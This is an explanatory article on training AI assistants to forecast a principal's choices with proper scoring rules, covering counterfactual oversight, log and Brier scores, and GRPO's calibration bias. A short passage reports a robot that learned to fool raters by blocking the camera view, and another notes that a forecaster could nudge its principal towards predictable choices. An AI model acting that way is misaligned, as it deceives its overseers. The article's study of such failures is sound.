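# Training AI models to predict a principal's choice with proper scoring rules

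## What does it mean to train a model to predict a principal's choice?

An AI model that acts for someone, its *principal*, needs to be able to tell what that person would want done. One approach is to train the model to forecast the principal's choices. Trainers show it a case, ask how likely the principal is to make each possible choice, and reward the answer according to what the principal actually chose. A principal can also be a group, such as a firm's partners or a panel of citizens. The method combines two older bodies of work. Statisticians worked out how to score probability forecasts so that forecasters gain nothing by reporting probabilities they don't believe, and AI safety researchers proposed using predictions of human judgments in place of constant human supervision.

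The owner of an online shop uses an assistant built on a language model to handle refund requests. Customers often ask for a refund on a package they have opened, a few days after the return window has closed. The owner approves 70% of these requests. She may be deciding based on things the assistant never sees, such as whether she remembers the customer's name from last year, or she may answer the same request differently on different days. If the principal were ten partners who took turns, 70% could also mean that seven of them always approve and three never do. An assistant that sees only the request can't tell these situations apart, and 70% is the right forecast in each.

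### From request to score

When a request comes in, the assistant assigns a probability to each choice the owner could make, here 0.7 to approval and 0.3 to refusal. These probabilities are its *predictive distribution*. A random draw then determines whether the owner reviews the request, say with a chance of one in a hundred. If she does, she answers it without seeing the forecast. Her answer is a *sampled judgment*, meaning one actual choice on one case by the principal or a stand-in. A *scoring rule*, which is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, is used to grade the forecast, and the training algorithm adjusts the model towards forecasts that score better. If the owner doesn't review the request, the forecast isn't graded, and the assistant uses it to decide how to deal with the customer.

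Most work in this area uses one of two rules. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, and higher is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores about −0.36 if the owner approves and −1.20 if she refuses. The *Brier score* is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The same forecast gets a penalty of 0.09 after an approval and 0.49 after a refusal. A forecast of 0.99 would have scored better on both rules after an approval but much worse after a refusal (−4.61 on the log score, 0.98 on the Brier score). Both rules are *strictly proper*, which means that over many such requests, stating the true probability gives a better average score than stating any other.

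The owner never has to tell the assistant "70%", and she may not know the figure herself. Each of her judgments is a yes or no, and the 70% is a frequency across many of them.

### Human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave an early full description of this arrangement in *Human in counterfactual loop* in the mid-2010s. People who discuss autonomous machines usually distinguish a system that runs unsupervised, a system that does what a human tells it to (human in the loop), and a system that acts while a human watches and may override it (human on the loop). Christiano added a fourth type, a system that rarely consults the human and instead does what it predicts the human would have told it to do.

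Each time the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. If the coin lands heads, a human receives the context and gives feedback, possibly long after the decision. If it lands tails, the system asks nobody. In either case, the system predicts the feedback the human would give on heads and uses that prediction in place of real feedback. Any real feedback is used to train and check the predictor. The coin also lets the system avoid predicting what the human would have said in a situation that did not happen. As long as it cannot tell how the coin will land, it can instead predict what the human will say if the coin lands heads, which is occasionally observed.

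Christiano prefers a predicted human to a real one partly because human time is expensive and human answers are slow. If the system rarely consults a person, she can oversee many machines at once, and they can act in seconds on questions that would take her hours. Rare consultation also gives her more time to think about each question. If a shop's assistant handled a million refund requests and consulted the owner on one in 100,000, she would see about ten. She could spend an afternoon on each, looking up the customer's history and thinking about the precedent, and the assistant would then be predicting her considered answers instead of hurried ones. Because the answers can take a long time, a large group could even fill her role, and Christiano mentions a "democracy-in-the-loop" as the extreme case.

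Ten judgments would not teach a weak model much, and Christiano did not assume they would. A weak model may have to consult its overseer regularly, though many similar models can share the data. A strong model can use related evidence. For example, someone who has heard the overseer say "please be careful with those boxes" can guess that she would object to a plan that involves dropping them.

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes counterfactual oversight as labelling a random subset of cases and training on them continuously, with the subset chosen only after the system has made its decision. Careful engineers already do something close to this to keep a deployed classifier up to date. Wei Dai later equated the two approaches in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (an oracle here is an AI that only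 answers questions), and stressed that the labels must come from a source the forecast has not influenced, so that predictions can't make themselves true.

Christiano argued that with a strong predictor, any failure of the system comes from either a wrong prediction or a mistake that human oversight would have let through anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), a longtime writer on AI risk, largely accepted this in an exchange with him but doubted that the predictor would be good enough. He expected that most systems anyone would want to build would not predict reliably at the most critical points. Scoring can settle only part of that disagreement. An average score over ordinary refund requests is weak evidence of how well the model predicts a rare, high-stakes request, and drawing one request in 100,000 for scoring will almost never select that one.

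### A probability, a sample and an action

Suppose the refund assistant gets a request that the owner has a 70% chance of approving. It might state a probability of 0.7 for approval. It might answer in the owner's place, saying "Sure, refund it" on some repeats and refusing on others. Or it might simply issue the refund. People describe all three as predicting the owner's choice, but they would produce different records even if the assistant forecast perfectly. Over a hundred such requests, the stated probability would be 0.7 every time, while the sampled answers would come to roughly 70 approvals and 30 refusals. The actions would also depend on a rule for turning forecasts into decisions. An assistant that always takes the owner's likelier choice would pay all hundred refunds. If a wrongly paid refund costs the shop far more than a wrongly refused one, the designer might have the assistant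 pay only when the probability of approval is above 0.8, and it would then refuse all hundred.

A *reward model* gives each response a number that reflects how likely human raters are to prefer it, and these numbers can be converted into probabilities. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip they preferred. They then trained a network to predict the answers by minimizing cross-entropy, which is the log score with its sign reversed. If the network gives two clips total scores of a and b, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)), so a lead of about 0.85 gives a probability of 70%. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. This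 resembles the coin scheme, except that the team mostly picked clips on which its predictors disagreed instead of drawing them at random.

Automated judges, language models that grade other models' answers in place of human raters, usually return only a verdict. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained judges to state a probability instead, which distinguishes an even split among raters from an 80/20 one and can still be turned into a verdict by applying a threshold. In one version of the training, each of 50,000 prompts had a single yes-or-no label, and a Brier or log reward scored the stated probability against it. This is like the shop assistant's situation, except that the labels came from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered under randomly chosen personas. When ratings lie on a scale, the model needs to learn the whole distribution. *Training a Conceptual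 Reasoning Judge* taught its model to spread its probability in a bell curve around a human expert's rating, because a model that only has to get the average right can predict 0.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 1.

A *user simulator* produces samples by playing the human side of a conversation, so that developers can test or train an assistant without real users. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained one on the users' turns in about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o scored 57.4% on coding and maths problems when these simulated users brought them, and 74.6% when an ordinary assistant model played the user. Real people are vaguer and less cooperative than the users an assistant model plays. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulator on users' next messages and their own reports of why they sent them, then uses it as a practice environment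 for training agents. A simulator that always gave the most likely reply would be a poor one, because much of its value lies in the variety of its replies.

A model can state the right probabilities and still fail to sample from them. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the same target ratio as the shop owner's: 70% A and 30% B. It correctly described the distribution as 0.70 and 0.30, but when asked 200 times to draw one answer, it gave A every time. Swapping the percentages changed its single answer to B, so it was responding to the instruction but not sampling. The same weakness appeared on 100 questions from public opinion surveys. Asking once for the distribution of answers gave an error of 0.22, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, while pooling the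 answers of 100 simulated respondents gave an error of 0.46.

Training can narrow the gap between stating a distribution and sampling from it. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small Qwen model to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model put a probability of 67.8% on heads. Training aimed at this fault reduced the figure to 4.1%, which is still about eight times too high. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares models on behavioral science tasks, found that the two abilities mostly went together, and that most general-purpose models were somewhat better at describing how people behave than at simulating them. Models built specifically on behavioral data tended to be better at simulating, and one of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating people and last at describing them.

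Once developers using the reward-model recipe have a predictor of what raters prefer, they train the main model to produce responses that the predictor scores highly, while keeping the model close to a reference model. *VRM* (2026) still describes this as the usual procedure. The resulting model makes no forecast of its own. In *imitation learning*, a system learns to do what a person did in the same situation, and a sample from its prediction becomes its action. An imitating refund assistant would pay about 70 requests in a hundred and refuse 30. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argued that much of machine learning already fits this description, since image classifiers copy human labelers and translation systems copy human translators. Developers often combine the two methods by using a reference model that has learned from human demonstrations.

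The rule for turning a forecast into an action matters a lot when the principal's important answers are rare. Yudkowsky imagined a vital remark that a human overseer would make in at least one round out of a hundred. A system that acts on the most likely answer would leave the remark out every time, even though its prediction in each round was reasonable.

### Honest probabilities and endorsed behavior

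Anyone who relies on such an assistant needs to know whether its probabilities are honest, meaning that they are the ones its information about the request best supports. Training can make them dishonest by, for example, rewarding the assistant more for stating 0.99 or 0.5 when its information best supports 0.7. The scoring rule, the training algorithm, and the quality and number of the owner's judgments all affect whether the probabilities are honest.

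An assistant can report honest probabilities and still act on them in ways the owner would not endorse. *Endorsement* means the principal's approval of an action after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over. Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* sets something close to this as the target, with an agent that picks the action its operator would consider good "upon reflection". A sampled judgment can fall well short of endorsement. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned from human ratings to hold its manipulator between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. A forecast that the raters would approve would have been correct, even though they would have withdrawn their approval after seeing the scene from the side. Similarly, if the shop owner, when tired, approves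 any request that comes with a long enough complaint, an accurate forecaster will give long complaints a high probability of approval. An assistant that acts on the forecast will then pay those customers, whether or not the owner would endorse that policy if she saw it.

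## Why does a proper scoring rule reward the true probabilities?

Meteorologists were the first to face the problem of dishonest probabilities. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) observed that a graded forecaster often finds it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather, and may end up "playing the system". Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that left forecasters nothing to gain by doing this. The refund assistant needs such a score at least as much, because training moves it towards whatever reports score best.

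### Proper and strictly proper rules

Let q be the true probability that the owner approves a request, and p the probability that the assistant reports. The report earns a score S(p, 1) if she approves and S(p, 0) if she refuses. She approves with probability q, so the expected score is

E(p, q) = q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

The rule is *proper* if E(q, q) ≥ E(p, q) for every p and every q, which means that no report scores better on average than the true probabilities. It is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when p = q, so that every other report scores worse on average. The condition has to hold for every q because the designer doesn't know in advance which requests the owner approves 70% of the time and which 20%. A rule that awards ten points for any report is proper but not strictly proper, and it is useless for training because the true probabilities score no better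 than any others.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy, the designer of Lisp, with the first clear statement of this idea, in 1956. Some authors treat scores as penalties and reverse the inequality, but the idea is the same.

### The log and Brier scores at 70%

Under the log score, the expected score is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope as p changes is

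q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

The slope is positive while p is below q, zero at p = q, and negative above it, so the expected score has a single peak at the true probability. For a request with q = 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × (−0.3567) + 0.3 × (−1.2040) = −0.611. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × (−0.1054) + 0.3 × (−2.3026) = −0.765. The overconfident report scores about 0.25 higher when the owner approves and about 1.10 lower when she refuses, and she refuses often enough that the losses outweigh the gains.

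The gap between the two averages, 0.154, is the *KL divergence*, the expected log score lost by reporting one distribution when another is true. With any number of possible choices, it equals the sum of qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), where qᵢ is the true probability of choice i and pᵢ is the reported one. It can't be negative. The logarithm of x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, so the sum of qᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) is at most the sum of pᵢ − qᵢ, which is zero because both lists of probabilities add up to 1. The divergence is the negative of the first sum, so it is at least zero, and it is zero only when the two lists agree. The log score is therefore strictly proper even if the owner can also offer store credit or a partial refund.

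For the Brier score, expanding the squares gives an expected penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term doesn't depend on the report. At q = 0.7 it is 0.21, and no forecaster with the same information can get below it. The second term is the squared difference between the report and q. It is zero for a report of 0.7 and 0.04 for a report of 0.9, which brings the total penalty for reporting 0.9 to 0.25. In Brier's own example, which has the same proportions, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another did best by reporting 0.3 every time, for a penalty of 0.42. That is twice 0.21 because Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his original score runs from 0 to 2.

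Both rules give the same report the best score, but they penalize other reports differently. On this request, reporting 0.5 or 0.9 brings a Brier penalty of 0.25, since both are 0.2 away from the true probability. On the log score, 0.5 scores −0.693, which is clearly better than 0.9. As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently no matter how much data is collected. Every real model will fall short of the true probabilities, so a designer still has to decide which mistakes matter most.

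### Why one answer per request is enough

The calculations above used the 70% chance of approval, but computing the scores doesn't require knowing it or repeating any request. If a principal answers 1,000 different requests once each, and each has a 70% chance of approval, about 700 will be approved. An assistant that reports p for every request gets a total log score of about 700 log p + 300 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.7.

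After an approval, the report that would have scored best is 1, and after a refusal it is 0. The average score is still highest at the true probability, because the effects of the two answers balance there. Suppose the principal approves 70% of the time. At a report of 0.7, raising the report slightly increases the log score after an approval at a rate of 1/0.7, or 1.43, and decreases it after a refusal at a rate of 1/0.3, or 3.33. The effect after a refusal is 7/3 times as large, but approvals are 7/3 times as common, so the two effects cancel on average. At a report of 0.9, the rates are 1.11 and 10, so lowering the report raises the average score.

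The Brier score balances at the same report with weaker pulls, 0.6 upwards from an approval and 1.4 downwards from a refusal. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, by Jolliffe and Stephenson, gives the general condition. In a proper rule with smooth scores, a refusal must pull p/(1 − p) times as hard as an approval when the report is p, so an outcome pulls harder relative to the other when the forecaster gave it less probability.

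Reporting the true probability gives the best score in expectation, but not necessarily on a particular batch. A batch of a hundred answers might contain 64 approvals or 77, and the report that scores best on that batch would then be 64% or 77%, whatever the true probability is.

### Rewards that fail

Several natural-looking rewards don't have this balance. The table gives the expected value of five rewards on a request with a 70% chance of approval. The Brier column shows a penalty, so lower is better.

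| Reported probability | Log score | Brier penalty | Spherical score | 1 − absolute error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.25 | 0.707 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | 0.21 | 0.762 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | 0.25 | 0.729 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1 | −∞ | 0.30 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

*One minus absolute error* gives the assistant a reward equal to the probability it assigned to what the owner did. If it reported a 0.7 chance of approval, it earns 0.7 points if she approves and 0.3 if she refuses. If she approves with probability 0.7, the expected reward for reporting p is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when p is 1. Raising the report adds as much reward when she approves as it removes when she refuses, so the assistant does best by assigning all the probability to the more common answer. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that the best report under this rule is 0 or 1 unless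 the true probability is exactly one half, in which case every report has the same expected reward.

Absolute error would be smallest at the true probability, say 0.7, if that probability were the target. But the trainer scores predictions against single answers, each recorded as 1 or 0. For 70 ones and 30 zeros, the prediction that minimizes absolute error is the median, which is 1, while the prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean, which is 0.7. Replacing squared error with absolute error would therefore train the assistant to sound certain.

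*Accuracy* gives one point if the owner makes the choice that the assistant rated likelier. Every report above 0.5 earns 0.70 on average, whether it is 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, class it as proper but not strictly proper. Training on accuracy alone gives the assistant no reason to state the right probability, so its stated probabilities can drift. Language models trained to answer questions usually get this kind of reward, with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, object that it rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and so encourages confident guessing.

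Rescaling can also make a proper rule improper. A perfect forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.21 on requests with a 70% approval rate and only 0.0475 on requests with a 95% rate, so raw penalties from two shops with different customers aren't comparable. Meteorologists therefore often report a *skill score*, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's penalty to a simple baseline's penalty. If the baseline comes from earlier data, the ratio only divides by a constant, so reporting the true probabilities still gives the best expected score. If it comes from the same answers that the assistant is forecasting, the divisor depends on those answers, and the assistant can improve its expected score by hedging, which means reporting probabilities other than the ones it believes. This gain shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

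### Where proper rules come from

The *spherical score* in the table treats the forecast as a vector with coordinates p and 1 − p, and divides the probability given to the owner's actual choice by the vector's length. The score is p / √(p² + (1 − p)²) after an approval, and after a refusal the numerator is 1 − p. The division scales every forecast to length 1, so only its direction matters. The expected score is the dot product of the scaled vector with the vector of true probabilities, which is largest when the two point in the same direction.

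The log, Brier and spherical scores belong to an infinite family of proper scoring rules, all of which have the same geometry. If the report is fixed at p and the true probability q varies, the expected score q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0) is a straight line in q. Each possible report gives one such line, and the highest line at each q gives the best expected score a forecaster can get. The upper edge of these lines is a curve G, which is convex (it bends upwards) because the upper edge of any set of straight lines is convex. A rule is proper when the line for each report p touches G at q = p, which makes the line a tangent to G there.

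The picture also works in reverse. Take any convex curve G on the interval from 0 to 1, let G′(p) be its slope at p, and define

S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p).

The expected score for reporting p is then G(p) + (q − p)G′(p), which is the height at q of the tangent drawn at p. Reporting the true probability q gives an expected score of G(q), the height of the curve itself. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so no other report has a higher expected score. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point, so every other report has a lower expected score.

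For the Brier score with its sign reversed, G(q) = −q(1 − q). The tangent at q = 0.9 has height −0.09 and slope 0.8, so its height at 0.7 is −0.25, while the curve's is −0.21. These are the two expected penalties from before, with their signs reversed. For accuracy, G(q) is the larger of q and 1 − q, which forms a V. Because the sides of the V are straight, all reports on the same side of 0.5 earn the same expected score. McCarthy and later Leonard Savage (1971) worked out this characterization for finite lists of outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery proved it in general.

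Schervish (1989) represents proper scoring rules as averages of decision costs over different thresholds, a result Gneiting and Raftery also treat. The shop's threshold of 0.8 for paying a refund makes sense if a wrongly paid refund costs four times as much as a wrongly refused one. Scoring the assistant by the cost of the resulting mistakes is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 0.81 and 0.99 lead to the same payment. Other shops would have other thresholds, and averaging the costs over thresholds spread across the whole range gives a strictly proper rule, because any wrong report leads to a worse decision at some threshold. Weighting every threshold t equally produces the Brier score, up to a constant factor. Weighting each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)) produces the log score, which is why the log score penalizes errors near 0 and 1 so heavily.

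When the owner has three or more choices, the log score is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the choice she makes, according to McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*. Suppose one assistant gives 0.6 to approval, 0.4 to store credit and 0 to refusal, another gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and she approves the request. Both get a score of log 0.6. Brier's original formula gives the first a penalty of 0.32 and the second 0.24, because it also counts how they divided the remaining 0.4. Whether ignoring that division is an advantage depends on whether an assistant should get credit for putting probability on a choice close to hers.

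### Adding rewards together

Designers who want to combine rewards can add a proper scoring rule to a strictly proper one, and the sum will be strictly proper. Reporting the true probabilities earns strictly more in expectation than any other report under the strictly proper rule, and at least as much under the other, so it earns strictly more under the sum. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) note in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* that mixing even an arbitrarily small share of a strictly proper rule into a proper one makes the result strictly proper.

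When the scoring rule makes up a small share of the reward, the incentive to report honestly is proportionally small. If the refund assistant's reward is its accuracy minus a tenth of its Brier penalty, honestly reporting 0.7 earns 0.679 on average, only 0.004 more than the 0.675 it would earn by reporting 0.9.

Adding an improper reward to a proper one can undo the guarantee. If the trainer subtracts the full Brier penalty from one minus the absolute error, the expected reward at q = 0.7 is 0.3 + 0.4p − 0.21 − (p − 0.7)², which peaks at p = 0.9. The Brier penalty keeps the best report below 1, but the absolute-error term still makes it 0.2 too high.

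Damani and colleagues use a sum of this sort for models that answer a question and state their confidence that the answer is right. The reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. For any given answer, the first part doesn't depend on the confidence, so the best confidence to state is still the true chance of being right, r. But the model also picks the answer, and with the Brier penalty alone it could get a perfect score by giving a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of 0. With the correctness point added, an answer with honest confidence earns r − r(1 − r), or r², on average, so the answer most likely to be right also has the highest average reward. This is no longer guaranteed if the log score replaces the Brier penalty. An answer with an even chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 available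 for a certainly wrong one. The refund assistant doesn't face this complication as long as it only forecasts, because the owner makes the choice.

### What "honest" means

The "true probability" of an approval depends on what the assistant knows. Suppose that half of these requests come from customers the owner remembers, and that she approves 95% of those and 45% of the rest. The overall rate is 70%. An assistant that sees only the request should report 0.7 every time, while one that also knows whether she remembers the customer should report 0.95 if she does and 0.45 if she doesn't. Both assistants are honest, but the better-informed one has an expected Brier penalty of 0.1475 instead of 0.21, so the score also rewards finding and using relevant information.

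Waghmare and Ziegel state the result for cases drawn at random, each with one outcome. A rule is strictly proper exactly when the only way to get the best expected score is to report, for practically every case, the distribution of outcomes given the information the forecaster has about that case. An honest probability is therefore the probability of the choice given the information used. Reporting it requires more than *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. An assistant that knew which customers the owner remembered but still reported 0.7 for every request would be perfectly calibrated, since she approves 70% of them. Its Brier score would still be worse by 0.0625 per request than if it had reported the probabilities given what it knew.

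The probability that the rule rewards also depends on which cases are scored. If the owner reviewed only requests that looked suspicious, and the assistant couldn't tell which ones she would review, its best report would be the approval rate among suspicious requests. Picking the reviewed requests at random avoids this.

The best probability for a model to report depends on how much it can compute as well as what information it has. Suppose the owner follows a fixed written policy, so that a long order history determines her answer. A model that can't work through the history may do best to report 0.7, even if it has all the information it needs. Damani and colleagues make the same point about questions with definite answers, where the objective probability of being right is 0 or 1 but a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain.

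### What the result assumes

The proof compares expected scores, so it applies to a forecaster that maximizes its expected score. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, includes this in the definition of a rational agent. People paid in money often don't maximize their expected score. A forecaster who receives one dollar minus the Brier penalty, and values money by its square root, would report about 0.65 when he believes 0.7, because he accepts a slightly lower average payment to lose less in the worse outcome. A model isn't paid money, but some training algorithms transform the scores before using them, which can shift the best report in a similar way.

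The report must also leave the outcome alone, or the assistant could raise its score by nudging the owner towards a more predictable choice.

Competition for rank removes the incentive to report the true probabilities, even when the underlying rule is strictly proper. Suppose ten assistants forecast one request with a 70% chance of approval, and the best score wins a prize that is split in a tie. If the other nine report 0.7, an assistant that also reports 0.7 expects a tenth of the prize. If it reports 0.71 instead, it wins the whole prize whenever the owner approves, which is 70% of the time. A developer who trains many models and keeps whichever scored best on a handful of cases creates a similar contest.

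Most of the older literature describes a forecaster who already holds a belief and may or may not report it. Jolliffe and Stephenson warn that even the phrase "true probability" is misleading in that setting, because the q in the proof is only what that forecaster believes. Training a neural network, by contrast, adjusts the network so that its output scores better. The proof does not require the network to contain a separate belief about the owner, or guarantee that the output would match such a belief if there were one. It also guarantees nothing about the output on cases unlike any that the trainers scored.

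A proper scoring rule does not guarantee that training will teach a model to report the true probabilities. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events with five strictly proper rewards, changing only the reward between runs. On 965 new questions, the model trained on the log score had a calibration error of 0.043, meaning that its stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about four percentage points on average. The model trained on the Brier score had a calibration error of 0.057 but a marginally better Brier score. This comparison used one training run per reward, so differences that small may be due to chance. Another reward, which put most of its weight on decision thresholds near 0.5, reduced the calibration error only from 0.110 before training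 to 0.095, although honest probabilities would have maximized that reward too.

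## Does reinforcement learning preserve the incentive for honest probabilities?

Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets its best average score by reporting honest probabilities. Reinforcement learning preserves this incentive if the algorithm only subtracts an average from the scores. But a common further step, dividing by how much the scores vary, can push the model towards reporting probabilities near 0 or 1.

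### How a model learns to write a number

Some forecasters don't need reinforcement learning. If the owner chooses from a short list and the assistant's output layer gives a probability for each choice, trainers can calculate how the score changes with each weight and adjust the weights directly. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) uses this method, on the grounds that when the right label is known, it reaches the same optimum without the randomness of sampling. A language model that reasons in text before writing "0.7" is harder to train this way, because the number comes after a long series of sampled words.

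Reinforcement learning works by trial and comparison instead. The trainer gives the model a refund request and samples several answers, each with its own reasoning and its own final number. A program extracts the numbers and scores them all against the one choice the owner made. The algorithm then makes the words of the better answers more likely and the words of the worse ones less likely. The amount by which it reinforces an answer is the answer's *advantage*. In *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced for training models on maths problems, the advantage is

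(score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose the owner has a 70% chance of approving a request, and the model's four forecasts of that chance are 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows each forecast's advantage under the negated Brier score, where higher is better. Only the last column of advantages includes the division.

| Report | If she approves | If she refuses | Average | Average with the division |
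|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.0725 | +0.1775 | +0.0025 | −0.64 |
| 0.7 (each) | −0.0025 | +0.0475 | +0.0125 | +0.05 |
| 0.9 | +0.0775 | −0.2725 | −0.0275 | +0.53 |

Without dividing by the standard deviation, the algorithm on average reinforces 0.7 most and discourages 0.9. With the division, it reinforces 0.9 about ten times as strongly as 0.7. The four scores have a standard deviation of 0.053 if the owner approves and 0.166 if she refuses, so the division reduces the effect of a refusal, relative to that of an approval, by a factor of about three.

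### Why the division pushes reports towards 0 or 1

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out this effect for yes-or-no outcomes. Let q again be the true probability of approval and S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) the scores for reporting p. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores of the model's reports after an approval and after a refusal. The true advantage of reporting p is

A(p) = q × (S(p, 1) − m₁) + (1 − q) × (S(p, 0) − m₀).

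Subtracting the group's average gives this quantity multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of answers in the group. The factor appears because each answer's own score makes up 1/G of the average that the algorithm compares it with. It is the same for every answer, so the direction of training doesn't change. If s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the scores after an approval and after a refusal, dividing by them gives approximately

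q × (S(p, 1) − m₁) / s₁ + (1 − q) × (S(p, 0) − m₀) / s₀.

The approximation assumes a large group and leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The model now trains as if the probability of approval were

(q/s₁) / (q/s₁ + (1 − q)/s₀).

With the spreads from the example, a true probability of 0.7 becomes a target of 0.88. As the reports move up towards that target, s₀ grows relative to s₁, which raises the target further. Bereket and Leskovec found this feedback in simulations with groups of 1,000 reports. The bias was negligible while the reports were spread evenly between 0 and 1, appeared once they gathered around the true probability, and grew as they became more overconfident.

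They showed the same pattern for the log and Brier scores, and expected it for other strictly proper rules but did not prove it. It does follow for smooth rules when the reports are close together. Under a proper rule, the upward pull of approvals and the downward pull of refusals must balance when the report p equals the true probability of approval, so a refusal has to pull p/(1 − p) times as hard as an approval. The spread of the scores is proportional to the strength of the pull, so dividing by the spread cancels that strength. Every approval then pulls the report up as hard as every refusal pulls it down. If the owner approves 70% of the time, the net pull is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 upwards, whatever the current report. A reward of one minus absolute error gives the same incentive, so the division in effect turns a strictly proper reward into an improper one.

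The result is exact when the group has only two answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The higher forecast wins whenever the owner approves and the lower one whenever she refuses, always by the same margin. At a 70% approval rate, the higher forecast therefore wins more often.

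The division does no such damage on maths problems. Each problem has one right answer, so the divisor doesn't vary with the outcome, and dividing every score in the group by it changes how much the problem counts in training but not which answer is best. The owner's choices are uncertain even given the request, so the divisor depends on what she happens to choose. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that the division made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise, but that removing it improved results when rewards were dense and noisy.

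With more than two choices, the distortion can take other forms. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *AlphaBet* that in large groups the target for each choice is its true probability divided by the spread of scores when that choice occurs, rescaled so that the targets add up to 1. The targets therefore match the true probabilities only when all the spreads are equal. Suppose the owner approves 50% of requests, offers store credit on 30% and refuses 20%. If the spreads are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the targets are 67%, 20% and 13%, which is overconfident. If the spreads are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, the targets are 33%, 40% and 27%, which wrongly makes store credit the most likely choice.

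### What happened in trained models

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on a toy model with 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own rate of yes answers, and each question had a single answer drawn at that rate. The model could report any whole percentage from 1 to 99, and its reward was the log score. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from an experiment in which biologists used CRISPR to lower the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time. The model had to state the probability that lowering a given gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes.

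They compared GRPO, with and without dividing by the standard deviation, to two algorithms that don't divide by it. *PPO* (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction from the actual reward. *RLOO* (REINFORCE leave-one-out) instead subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, simulated | Accuracy, genes |
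|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

On the simulated questions, standard GRPO drove the reported probabilities to 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and to 1% for every category below it. The size of the error fits this behavior, because the true rates were drawn evenly from 0 to 1, so those above one half average about 75%, 24 points below 99%.

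This problem doesn't appear in the accuracy columns, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss it. The shop would notice, because an assistant that pays refunds only when it predicts a probability of approval above 0.8 should refuse a request with a 70% chance of approval, but an assistant trained with the division would pay it.

The gene result probably overstates what a careful developer would get from standard GRPO. The GRPO model's validation reward started to fall early in training, and a developer watching it would have stopped sooner. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the model at the same late step as the others because they wanted to see where each algorithm ended up.

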